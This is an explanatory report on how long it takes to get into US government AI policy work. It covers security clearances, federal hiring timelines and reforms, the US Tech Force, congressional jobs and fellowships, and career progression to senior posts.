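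Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 favourable preliminary determinations in 2025. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of that year estimates that these determinations saved an average of 132 days each.

The 80 per cent figure is less informative about Top Secret applicants because it covers everyone in vetting, including people in low-risk jobs. A large part of the rise in preliminary determinations in spring 2026 came from the Department of Agriculture, where the number for the lowest tier of investigation tripled. The council has no central source for the data and collects them from each agency separately, and only about half the agencies responded. A preliminary determination also lets people start work but does not necessarily give them access to classified material. That may be enough for a CISA analyst who has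 unclassified drafts to write, but it is little use to someone who works entirely in a secure room.

An *interim clearance* goes further and gives temporary access to classified information while the investigation continues. According to Jones, contractors can receive one only if the government has found no adverse information about them, and it normally lasts no more than a year. An interim Top Secret clearance doesn't automatically give access to compartmented intelligence, and some nuclear, NATO and communications security material requires a final clearance. The government can withdraw an interim clearance without giving the holder a right of appeal. There is no published average for how long one takes to get.

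Federal agencies use interim clearances unevenly for their own hires. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research group, suggests that officials may overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be denied. Officials risk blame if they approve an interim clearance and something goes wrong, but probably not if they make a good candidate wait. LawAI therefore recommends that agency leaders make clear they will support staff who use interim clearances.

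### Transfers and priority cases

Someone who already has a clearance can often skip most of the wait. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions, and within the Pentagon this takes about two days. It is unclear how well the system works elsewhere, because GAO found in 2024 that the responsible offices lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances. An intelligence agency may still want its own polygraph, and an earlier clearance may not speed things up, according to the University of Kansas guide. An open alert from the automated checks can also stop a move to a new programme, and there is no set time for resolving it.

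People who leave cleared work lose access to classified material but keep their eligibility for a set period. A Pentagon analyst who moves to a think tank and returns to government within that period may therefore avoid another eight months of waiting.

A few people get a first clearance in weeks or even days. LawAI reports that this has happened for political appointees needed for urgent work, such as responding to a crisis. It cites Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff's book *Unit X*, which describes cases speeding up when staff knew that an agency head or the White House cared about them. The law sets no minimum time for a clearance. If officials can finish some cases in days, much of the usual delay is probably time in a queue, although complicated histories need more checking.

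Giving some cases priority makes others wait. DCSA's backlog of investigations grew again in spring 2026, from about 101,000 cases to 121,000, after falling for most of the previous year and a half. LawAI, writing about the Tech Force, which aimed to recruit 1,000 technologists a year, doubts that agencies could keep up a rushed pace for long without more staff. Kupor, the OPM director, said the recruits would go through the normal clearance process, though agencies had promised to handle their cases as efficiently as possible.

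An applicant can't request this treatment, and a junior analyst will rarely have a sponsor important enough to do so. If the administration wanted faster clearances for AI staff, Jay Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force, would be well placed to arrange them because he also oversees vetting policy for national security jobs as director of national intelligence. Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has the same responsibility for other federal posts.

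### AI policy jobs without a clearance

Plenty of AI policy work uses only unclassified information. Federal Trade Commission lawyers who investigate deceptive claims about AI usually don't need a clearance, and neither do NIST specialists who draft voluntary standards or most legislative assistants in members' offices. Think tank researchers don't need one unless they work on classified government contracts. Clearances are common at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and in some export control work. CAISI's model tests are unclassified, but its staff work with agencies that run classified ones, so requirements may vary between posts. The job notice normally states the level required.

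Every federal employee goes through some vetting, even without a clearance. Many civilian jobs are *public trust* positions, whose holders see no secrets but could damage government operations or public confidence through misconduct. The most sensitive of these are in the same high-risk tier as Top Secret posts and need a comparable investigation. For example, an official who runs a large government database but has no classified duties could fill in a long form and wait months for a final decision, though a preliminary determination would often let them start within a few weeks.

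## Why is federal hiring slow, and have reforms sped it up?

Background checks account for only part of the wait for a federal job. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2024, agencies took an average of 101 days to fill a post. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) sets a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027.

Agencies were already missing this target by about 20 days in October 2010, according to Federal News Network's *OPM plan cuts hiring time* (2010). The following July, the outlet's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (2011) reported an average of just over 100 days, down from roughly 180 a year earlier. If agencies measured hiring time the same way throughout, it fell sharply in that year and barely improved over the next thirteen.

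### From approved vacancy to first day

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security wants a GS-13 analyst to work on export rules for AI chips, and fills the job through the competitive service. OPM's model for such a hire, OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, allows these numbers of calendar days:

| Step | Who does it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need, request the hire and review the job description | Manager, with some help from human resources (HR) | 3 |
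| Confirm what the job requires and how to assess applicants | Manager and HR | 5 |
| Write and post the announcement | HR | 2 |
| Receive applications | HR | 10 |
| Assess applicants | HR | 15 |
| Send the manager a list of the best ones | HR | 1 |
| Interview, check references and choose | Manager | 15 |
| Make a tentative offer and get an answer | HR and security office | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | HR and security office | 10 |
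| Make the official offer and get an answer | HR | 2 |
| Complete the paperwork for the first day | HR | 14 |

The early steps rely on a *job analysis*, which lists the job's main tasks and the skills they require. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that an agency can reuse an old analysis if the job has barely changed, but should do a new one for a post unlike its existing ones. An agency creating its first AI post therefore has more work to do than one replacing a contract specialist.

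HR then writes the announcement, which must contain 18 items, including the starting pay and instructions for claiming veterans' preference. This preference gives people who served in the armed forces an advantage in hiring. After the closing date, HR checks that applicants are legally eligible, then that they are qualified. It ranks the qualified applicants and sends the manager a list of the best, called a *certificate*. The manager decides how many of them to interview and how many times.

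On average, agencies keep close to this schedule until a candidate accepts an offer. *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), a chart from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, splits the 101 days into 55 before acceptance and 46 between acceptance and the first day. OPM's model allows 54 and 26, so 20 of the 21 extra days come after acceptance. The chart doesn't date the split, which may come from a year before fiscal 2024.

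During those 46 days, the agency starts the background check and makes a formal offer, and the new employee gives notice and may move house. The Federation of American Scientists says that checks take longer than necessary when nobody explains the forms or the timetable to the candidate. Some candidates take another job in the meantime, and the manager has to choose again. There is no public data on how often this happens.

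The average also doesn't show some long delays near the start of the process. If the job description is out of date, revising it can take weeks or months. Late budgets also cause delays, because a manager who doesn't know next year's budget may put off recruiting. Between fiscal 2010 and 2022, Congress and the president enacted 47 stopgap funding measures, lasting from 1 to 176 days.

### What the clock leaves out

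Official hiring time runs from the date a manager confirms the need for a hire to the new employee's first day. OPM's *Time to Hire Overview* (2023) explains that HR staff can enter the starting date themselves, or the software can set it at two days before someone approves the request. Either way, a manager may already have spent months arguing for the post. Since October 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14356 has required a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy. The wait for that approval may also go uncounted, depending on when the agency records the need.

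Time-to-hire figures exclude failed searches because nobody starts work. In fiscal 2024, about 12 per cent of hiring managers reported choosing nobody from their list of candidates, and 39 per cent of those said none of the candidates satisfied them. If the agency advertises again under a new request, the count of days restarts from zero.

The 101-day average slightly overstates a successful applicant's wait, because in OPM's model ten of those days pass before the job is announced. But someone who is hired on her fifth application may have been looking for a year. The average also covers every kind of job, and those that require a Top Secret clearance usually take longer to fill.

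The data also have some weaknesses. Each year 24 agencies send OPM their number of hires and three averages, according to OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*. An agency that starts counting later in the process will report shorter hiring times. Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*, reported that GAO's inspector general found that GAO, which audits other agencies' figures, had left some data out of its own fiscal 2024 calculations and had been inconsistent about when hiring began.

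OPM's March 2026 goals document uses the fiscal 2024 average hiring time as its baseline and gives no result for 2025. A 2025 figure would be hard to compare with earlier ones. Trump froze most civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and later extended the freeze to 15 October, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Agencies hired only about 68,000 people that year, while 317,000 left, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. With so few hires, many of them in the exempt fields, the average could have changed a lot even if no agency became faster or slower at filling a given job.

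### Tests instead of self-ratings

Until recently, most agencies assessed applicants by asking them to rate their own skills. A questionnaire listed the skills for the job, often with a scale from 1 to 5, and HR used the scores to rank applicants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 90 per cent of competitive announcements open to the public relied entirely on such a questionnaire and an HR review of the résumé.

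Self-assessments favour people who give themselves top marks. HR staff are seldom specialists in the work, so they may struggle to tell an experienced machine learning engineer from someone who has copied the right phrases from the job announcement. Madison and Menchaca (2025) conclude in *Beyond the checkbox* that self-assessments do little to distinguish between candidates. The hiring manager may get a list of confident people who can't do the job, and have to start again.

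Under skills-based hiring, applicants take a test, complete a sample of the work or answer a fixed set of interview questions. People who do the job help review résumés and conduct interviews. Agencies drop degree requirements that the work doesn't justify. They also share certificates, so one agency can hire someone another has already assessed.

A test takes longer to run than a questionnaire, so testing can save time only by reducing failed searches and letting results be reused. An agency that hires from a shared certificate can skip the announcement, application period, assessment and drawing up of a list, which together take 28 days in OPM's model. OPM's *Trust but verify* explains that applicants can also use one set of test results for several jobs.

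The policy of hiring based on assessed skills has lasted through three presidential terms. In June 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13932, which required agencies to replace unnecessary education requirements with assessments of skill. The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, required OPM to plan a move to "technical assessments", defined as job-specific tests that let candidates demonstrate their skills and don't rely mainly on self-ratings. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14170, which called for a new federal hiring plan.

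The resulting Merit Hiring Plan, of 29 May 2025, required agencies to immediately stop ranking applicants by their self-ratings, although agencies may still use these to check minimum qualifications. Agencies must now use at least one technical or alternative assessment for every competitive hire. The plan also changed how they draw up certificates, the lists of applicants they refer to hiring managers. Since 2010 they had sorted applicants into broad groups, such as "best qualified" and "well-qualified". Under the new "rule of many", an agency refers either the applicants who meet a passing score or a set number or percentage of applicants.

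Some of the plan's other requirements have little to do with skills. The Congressional Research Service reports that announcements for jobs at GS-5 and above had to include four essay questions, including one on how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. These questions might discourage engineers who would do well in a coding test from applying.

It is unclear how much difference removing degree requirements can make. Kupor, the OPM director, told a House committee in March 2026 that the government had "strict degree and tenure requirements in almost every job", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions* (2026). But the usual policy analyst posts have no degree requirement, so better assessments should matter more for them.

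### Adoption, speed and quality

In fiscal 2024, only about 20 per cent of positions used competency-based assessments, which measure the abilities a job requires. OPM's targets are 75 per cent for fiscal 2026 and 100 per cent for 2027. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* says that agencies have continued to move from degree-based to skills-based hiring.

Cost is one obstacle. To defend a test against a discrimination claim, an agency needs evidence that the test measures what the job requires. Developing such a test by the traditional method can cost more than half a million dollars and take many months, according to the Niskanen Center, the think tank that published Madison and Menchaca's study. Few agencies would spend that much to hire two AI evaluators. The expense is easier to justify if twenty agencies share the test, but they have to trust each other's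 results.

Sharing lists of candidates between agencies often doesn't speed up hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes agencies that screened candidates from a shared list two or three times, creating more work than if each had recruited alone. Others asked for candidates and then hired slowly, or no longer needed them by the time the list was ready. In August 2024, OPM and the White House budget office told agencies to check existing shared lists before starting a new search, but they mostly didn't. The federation suggests involving the agencies' own experts in designing the assessment, so that managers accept the results.

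Very little evidence shows whether the reforms have made hiring faster or better. OPM's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2026) says the agency no longer has a permanent evaluation team. OPM's study of the Merit Hiring Plan will look at which parts agencies have adopted, what obstacles they face and what data exist. OPM was still developing its main measures of success and expected the government-wide hiring data to be incomplete. GAO, quoted by HR Dive, said staff departures had reduced OPM's "institutional knowledge and operational capacity".

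The breakdown of the 101 days gives some reason to doubt that better assessments will bring the average down to 80. Agencies took only about a day longer than the model to get an accepted offer, so most of the overrun would remain even with perfect tests. Better tests could still spare managers a second search, but the official average would not reflect that. Agencies are also trying software. In *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*, Robles (2026) reported in August that OPM was exploring AI tools for its job site and hiring system.

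### Ways around the ordinary process

Agencies have several legal ways to avoid a full competition or a permanent commitment.

| Route | What the agency can skip | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Rating, ranking and veterans' preference | Advertise the job and check minimum qualifications |
| Schedule A | The competitive service's rating and ranking | Follow its own procedures and give veterans any preference they are due |
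| Term appointment | A permanent commitment | Hold the usual competition, unless it combines the appointment with another authority |
| Personnel exchange | Competition for the job | Agree terms with the person's employer and check for conflicts of interest |

*Direct-hire authority* is for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. *Schedule A* covers excepted jobs for which ordinary competition would be impractical. A *term appointment* normally lasts one to four years. It suits a temporary project, and a manager may get one approved more easily than a permanent post.

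In a *personnel exchange*, an agency borrows someone from another employer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for example, a university professor can work at an agency for up to two years, extendable to four, while remaining on the university's payroll. This can bring an established researcher into government quickly, but it's little use to a new graduate, who has no employer to borrow them from.

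None of these routes removes vetting, and they save less time than their names suggest. Assessing applicants and drawing up the certificate take 16 days in OPM's model, so if direct hiring eliminated both steps, the 101-day average would fall to 85. The actual saving would be smaller because someone still has to check that applicants meet the minimum requirements. Managers also have to know about these authorities to use them, and in fiscal 2024, 26 per cent of hiring managers were unaware of the flexibilities available to them.

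### The US Tech Force

OPM announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It wanted 1,000 recruits each year, most of whom would be early in their careers and stay for up to two years. OPM would find and test the candidates, and agencies would hire and pay them under Schedule A. LawAI thought the testing stage might add only a few weeks.

Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* reported that Kupor had hoped to have the full cohort as soon as the end of March. Applications closed on 2 February. In the spring, OPM sent agencies just over 700 candidates on three shared certificates, according to The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*. By late May, agencies had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten people had started work.

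For most recruits, then, a supposedly faster process had already taken nearly four months from the application deadline. The average competitive hire takes less time, even counting the weeks before the deadline. As in ordinary hiring, much of the delay came after an agency had chosen someone.

Tech Force hiring sped up over the summer and autumn. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported about 60 at work in June and just about 500 on 17 November, eleven months after the announcement. Robles (2026) gave the same November figure in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

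Officials blamed several things for the slow start. Some HR offices thought they had to give priority to laid-off federal workers, as they would for many ordinary vacancies. Kupor said that the rule didn't apply to the Tech Force's hiring authority. OPM could correct this misunderstanding of the law with a clear instruction. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post.

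Agencies also caused delays because they weren't used to hiring from a central list and their HR staff had other work to do. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even when the Tech Force supplied the candidates.

Agencies had to pay the programme's salaries from their existing budgets, which LawAI had warned could delay hiring. The salaries were also high, at $150,000 to $200,000, because recruits enter at the equivalent of GS-14. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade. A manager might well hesitate to pay a recent graduate as much as a team leader who had spent a decade reaching that grade.

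Recruiting managers from industry was slower still. About 40 companies had agreed to support the programme, partly by letting experienced managers take leave to work for the government, but in late May only three or four managers were going through onboarding. In March, the Justice Department had approved a plan for these managers to keep their deferred pay, such as company shares they would receive later. That settled one legal question, but ethics experts were still uneasy because an official could be working on matters that affect a company whose shares they expect to receive.

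The Tech Force is only a partial test of whether reforms have sped up hiring for AI policy work, because most of its listed projects involve building software, modernising data or introducing AI into government services. LawAI pointed out that evaluating advanced models would fit the programme but wasn't on the original list. In June the Pentagon launched its own recruiting effort within the Tech Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*), and Kupor plans more tracks for individual departments.

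A Tech Force career may also be short, because the jobs don't lead automatically to permanent ones and recruits who want to stay may have to compete with everyone else. A House bill described by Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, would make staying easier. LawAI proposes an executive order that would let people who finish the programme take competitive service jobs without competing again, as former Peace Corps volunteers already can.

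OPM wants more such recruits, and its August guidance set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33 per cent of hires from outside the government (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Willing applicants may be harder to find after the 2025 cuts. In November, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) described Kupor and the transportation secretary trying to interest students at a Texas university in federal careers.

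### The AI Talent Surge and the Presidential Management Fellows

The Tech Force has put about twice as many people to work as its closest predecessor, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, in slightly less time. The surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to LawAI. The comparison is rough because the two programmes recruited for different jobs. OPM approved direct hiring for several kinds of AI specialist across the government in December 2023, so a lack of legal authority was probably not the surge's main constraint. It is hard to say whether agencies were short of money, candidates or interest without knowing how many posts they tried to fill.

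The Presidential Management Fellows programme gives clearer evidence about managers' willingness to hire. OPM screened the applicants and named the best as finalists (825 in the class of 2024). Agencies then chose whom to interview and hire. In the programme's last ten years, on average, half the finalists got no federal job.

These finalists had already passed OPM's assessment, and agencies had an existing process for hiring them. But an agency had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist it hired, on top of the salary, and could avoid the fee by hiring someone else. LawAI thinks this discouraged agencies from using the programme, and that slow hiring may have led some finalists to take other jobs. The figures don't separate finalists whom no agency wanted from those who gave up waiting.

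The smaller US Digital Corps, which recruited early-career technologists, avoided some of this. The General Services Administration employed the fellows itself and matched them with agencies, taking both sides' preferences into account. Its 2024 class had only 70 fellows, hired at GS-9, but the programme aimed to move them into permanent jobs. It hasn't brought in a new class since Trump returned to office.

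## Is Congress a faster way in?

A congressional office can hire someone in weeks because it doesn't have to follow OPM's process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Members and Committees* describes the chamber as several hundred separate employers with about 10,000 staff between them. The Senate has another 5,000 or so, in 100 senators' offices and 24 committee offices, according to the Senate Employment Office's *Senate office opportunities*.

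A House member's office can hire a legislative assistant to cover AI without writing a job analysis, ranking the applicants or drawing up a certificate. It may not even advertise the job, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Resume Bank* lets it look through résumés and contact a candidate directly. After a few interviews and usually a writing test, the member or the chief of staff decides. Most posts need no clearance at the start, so the new assistant can begin as soon as they are free. Staff of the intelligence and armed services committees are the main exception.

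Congress has no official average to compare with the agencies' 101 days, but the election calendar gives some idea of the pace. The election was on 3 November 2026 and new members' terms begin on 3 January 2027, so each has two months to build an office. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee were looking for lawyers and policy staff the day after the election, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026).

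Even when offices hire quickly, an applicant can take a long time to find a job. NOTUS spoke to a former member of Kamala Harris's staff who had applied for 70 jobs since losing their own, 25 of them on Capitol Hill, and had spent hours on applications, writing tests and final-round interviews. Because there is no central competition, a candidate who narrowly misses a job in one office usually has to start again at the next.

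### From intern to staff director

People usually start with an internship and spend much of it answering phones. A staff assistant runs the front desk, and a legislative correspondent drafts replies to constituents. Legislative assistants are the most junior staff with their own policy subjects. The legislative director manages them, and the chief of staff runs the office.

80,000 Hours says a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, which leaves roughly a year for each of the two junior jobs. Few posts require formal credentials. Legislative directors often have at least five years' experience and committee staff directors more than ten, though this varies widely between offices.

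Roll Call's *House employee survey shows discontent with pay* (2019) reported that 53.3 per cent of House employees were under 32, as were 61.8 per cent of those in members' own offices.

The table gives median pay in 2025, adjusted to 2026 dollars. The House column comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), and the Senate column from the agency's companion study.

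| Post | House member's office | Senator's office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | $58,173 |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | $68,551 |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | $93,124 |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | $176,778 |
| Chief of staff | $190,046 | $227,901 |

Committees pay more because they hire specialists. The Congressional Research Service found that median pay on House committees was $129,509 for a professional staff member, the standard policy job, and $149,718 for a counsel. Subcommittee staff directors earned $196,982 and full committee staff directors $228,032, about the legal maximum. A few mid-career experts join committees without working their way up in a member's office.

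These medians are a poor guide to starting salaries. The studies cover only people who held the same title in the same office for a full year, and they exclude House members in their first year. The minimum salary for House staff is $45,000. Omar Awan told a House subcommittee that offices have no reliable benchmark for setting salaries (*Testimony of Omar Awan*, 2026). He had spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative arm, most recently as its director of strategy.

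Promotion raises pay much faster than staying in the same job does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) put the average increase at 5.8 per cent for each year on the job. At that rate, a staff assistant earning the median salary would need nearly five years to reach a legislative assistant's pay. Someone promoted twice in two or three years gets there in about half the time.

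Competition is toughest for entry-level jobs. According to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, more than 5,750 interns worked in House members' offices in 2025, or about 13 for each of the 435 voting members. An office typically has one or two staff assistants, and the job may not open up in a given year. Many interns return to college and never apply, but people with Hill experience still far outnumber the first jobs available to them.

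### Fellowships

Technical specialists can skip the junior jobs through a fellowship. The fellow works full-time in a congressional office while an outside organisation pays them, so the office gets an expert without using its own budget. (Some critics object to who those outside funders are.)

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of the main programmes and has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Applicants must be US citizens and have either a doctorate, or a master's in engineering plus at least three years' professional experience. Fellows serve for a year from September. AAAS and about 30 partner societies, which each choose and pay their own fellows, place around 30 to 35 people in Congress each year.

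TechCongress, whose first fellows arrived in 2016, recruits people with technology backgrounds and doesn't require a doctorate. Its placements last about a year. The Horizon Institute's fellowship covers AI and biotechnology, among other fields, and supports people for up to two years. All three programmes reject most applicants.

80,000 Hours recommends Horizon and TechCongress to people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years, because these fellowships can get someone "in the room" quickly. Fellows do start at a level that puts them in the room, but they may wait a long time to start. AAAS has usually closed its main application round on 1 November for fellowships that begin the following September. A successful applicant waits ten months, about three times as long as the average agency hire, and may then have to find an office willing to take them. Someone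 who could get a legislative assistant's job directly would start sooner.

A fellowship also doesn't guarantee a job afterward. To keep a fellow, the office needs a vacancy and money for a salary, which for someone with a doctorate may be less than the stipend. AAAS has said that roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its fellows go on to work in policy. That estimate includes its agency fellows, who greatly outnumber those in Congress, and "policy" covers nonprofits and think tanks as well as government. The share who stay on as congressional staff must be lower. The estimate also doesn't separate out fellows who would have entered policy anyway, and people who apply for a year in Washington are already inclined to stay.

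### Turnover and sudden job loss

House offices lose staff much faster than Senate offices. The House's average turnover index was 0.72 in 2025, compared with 0.29 in the Senate, according to *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* by LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff.

Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022) explains that LegiStorm's turnover measure gives more weight to higher-paid posts. A House chief of staff earns about three times as much as a staff assistant, so losing one raises the index by more. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 72 per cent of staff left, and the index can't show how many did. It does suggest that an applicant with offers from both chambers would find the Senate steadier.

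*Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* (Hetrick, 2023) reports that House staff turnover was 55 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. In response, the House raised members' office budgets by 21 per cent in 2022 and introduced the $45,000 minimum salary. The extra money helped a little, as retention improved by 8 per cent that year, but turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001.

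Staff can also lose their jobs abruptly when a member retires or is defeated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016*. Even an excellent legislative assistant will be out of work in January if their boss loses in November.

Committee staff jobs depend on which party holds the majority as well as on the staff's own boss. The chair hires the majority's staff, and the senior minority member hires the rest. By long-standing convention, House committees give the majority about two-thirds of the staff money. When control changes, the losing party's share falls to about one-third, and it has to let go of about half its staff. *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) reported that the House spent $13.1 million on the Judiciary Committee in 2025. On that split, a change of control would move roughly $4.4 million a year from one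 party's staff to the other's.

### Hiring after the November 2026 elections

Voters have just ended Republican control of both the House and the Senate, according to KSL's *Congress returns to a changed Washington after GOP's election wipeout*. *Republicans reel from staggering losses in return to Capitol Hill* (Bullis and Green, 2026) reports that Democrats will have more than 250 House seats, at least 36 more than the 215 they won in 2024.

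A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, so across 36 seats Republicans lose and Democrats gain up to 648 jobs, not counting committees or the Senate. Far fewer are policy jobs, because many staff help constituents in the district or deal with the press. If three or four people in each office work on legislation, the change of party affects 108 to 144 policy jobs. Only some of those cover AI, usually alongside other subjects.

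Retirements and promotions open up more posts. Thousands of congressional jobs were open by the end of November, according to *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). Lawmakers and other experts wanted former agency staff for their knowledge of how federal programmes work. Newcomers will therefore compete with people who have years of government experience and lost their jobs in the 2025 cuts.

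Much of the early demand is for lawyers to investigate the Trump administration, and Macagnone describes dozens of attorneys and other aides preparing to do so. One former Senate counsel asked whether recruits were ready "to not sleep very much" and to have every footnote examined. House Judiciary also advertised for policy and legislative staff, but a machine learning engineer would probably do better with the science or commerce committees, or with a new member interested in technology.

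Republican staff face a much harder winter, and *GOP Staffers at Holiday Parties Bemoan Slow Start to 2028* (Welborn, 2026) links their complaints to a bad job market in Washington. Democrats had the same problem two years earlier. Roll Call's *Spring brings no relief for Dem job seekers on the Hill* (2025) reported that some former Democratic aides were still looking for work nearly five months after the party's 2024 losses, and that offices were slow to hire.

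### How party ties affect later jobs

Applicants normally have to choose a party before they apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Member Resume Bank* has separate Democratic and Republican versions for offices opening in January. The Senate Employment Office's *Congressional employment resources* also lists résumé banks run by factions, such as the centrist New Democrat Coalition and the conservative Republican Study Committee.

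The Senate office tells job seekers that hiring managers often want people who share the senator's political interests. Managers may also consider ties to the senator's state, particularly for entry-level jobs. Someone who grew up in Ohio and studied in Texas would have a stronger case with offices from those states than with one from Vermont.

People rarely switch parties later. 80,000 Hours warns that donating to a candidate or joining a partisan student group can create opportunities with one party and limit them with the other, especially for posts with close political vetting. Fellowship programmes are nonpartisan, but a fellow spends the year working for a member of Congress from one party, and later employers may infer the fellow's politics from that.

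The value of a party tie also depends on who is president, because presidents often choose political appointees from their own party's congressional staff. A Democrat who joins a committee's staff in January 2027 will help the majority set its agenda but is unlikely to be appointed before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A Republican who has just lost a committee job could be appointed immediately. Either can apply for a career post in an agency, where hiring is formally nonpartisan, or for a job at one of Congress's nonpartisan support bodies, such as GAO.

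### Low pay and broad portfolios

The median House legislative director, who manages a policy team, earns only about $2,000 more than the bottom of the range CAISI advertised for its AI research scientist. Tech Force recruits start at $150,000 or more, nearly twice what a House legislative assistant makes. For a law graduate with large debts or an engineer with an industry salary, the lower pay may be enough to rule out Congress. A recent graduate with a bachelor's degree gives up much less, since median pay for a staff assistant is close to starting pay at GS-7.

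Congressional assistants have little time to study AI in depth. 80,000 Hours says they commonly work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. An assistant who split such a week equally between AI and three other subjects would have about 15 hours for AI, and a sudden dispute over energy prices could take up most of them. Assistants quickly learn how bills, budgets and agencies fit together, but they may go months without reading a technical paper. Committee staff can specialise more, which is one reason ambitious assistants try to move to committees.

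Congress is still probably the quickest way into government for someone who wants to work on AI policy in 2027. An assistant hired for the new Congress could be briefing a member in January, and a job in a House office has a reasonable chance of lasting the member's two-year term. An applicant for a cleared agency post might spend much of the first year waiting. The congressional route suits people who can live on the salary, don't mind working for a party and could cope with losing the job at short notice.

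### Where staff go next

Awan lists lost expertise and reduced legislative capacity among the ways turnover hurts the House. An aide who leaves after two years may have barely learned the work, but leaving can still be good for them if they take what they learned to another job that affects policy.

Many people who leave Congress stay close to policy. In 2025, a record 866 members and staff went from Congress into lobbying, 60 per cent more than in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress*. The previous record was 777, in 2007. Even the 2025 total equals only about 6 per cent of the roughly 15,000 people who work for the two chambers, so most people on the Hill don't move into lobbying in any one year.

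Former aides also move into senior government jobs. 80,000 Hours says most White House staff arrive with years of experience in Congress, agencies or think tanks, and that employers in Washington often value three years on the Hill more than three years at a think tank. A few former aides return to Congress as members. *These incoming members of Congress have been here before* (Heller, 2026) describes some who were elected in November.

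These examples show that a short stay in Congress can lead to influence, but they don't show how often it does. The lobbying count doesn't cover aides who left for an agency, a law firm or a job outside politics, and those who left politics go unnoticed. Lobbying is also an awkward kind of success for someone who joined to work in the public interest. An aide who spent two years on AI bills and then lobbies for an AI developer may have more access to lawmakers than before, but the developer decides what to ask them for.

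## How many years does it take to reach a senior post?

Career officials usually need well over ten years in government to reach a senior post, while a political appointee can start in one. A senior post here means one with the authority to approve a rule, a budget line or a position. Pay is a poor guide to seniority, because an experienced analyst can earn a good salary without that authority.

At the Bureau of Industry and Security, an assistant secretary or a deputy usually signs the export rules, including those on AI chips. One deputy, Matthew Borman, signed many of them as a career official. An office director can often decide how to divide the office's existing funds, but a new budget line needs approval from the department's leadership, the White House budget office and Congress. Directors can ask for new positions, but a committee in each agency now has to approve every vacancy.

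By this standard, a GS-13 analyst isn't senior. A GS-15 division chief is borderline, since chiefs often recommend hires and spending for someone above them to approve. Most members of the Senior Executive Service (SES) qualify, as do most deputy assistant secretaries, who rank just below the assistant secretaries who run large parts of a department. Deputy assistant secretaries may be career officials or appointees.

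### The fastest climb from GS-9

Suppose a 24-year-old with a master's degree joined the Commerce Department as a GS-9 policy analyst before OPM abolished the *time-in-grade* rule this autumn. The rule required her to spend 52 weeks at each grade before moving to the next. Policy jobs normally skip GS-10, so the earliest steps in a table from My Federal Retirement, a site for federal employees, go from GS-9 to GS-11, GS-12 and GS-13 at one-year intervals. The table continues at the same pace through GS-14 to GS-15, where it also allows one year.

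| Rank | Earliest age | Usual way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 24 | First job |
| GS-11 | 25 | Career ladder |
| GS-12 | 26 | Career ladder |
| GS-13 | 27 | Career ladder in some offices, competition in others |
| GS-14 | 28 | Competition for a vacancy |
| GS-15 | 29 | Competition for a vacancy |
| SES | 30 | Competition, then approval by a review board that OPM runs |

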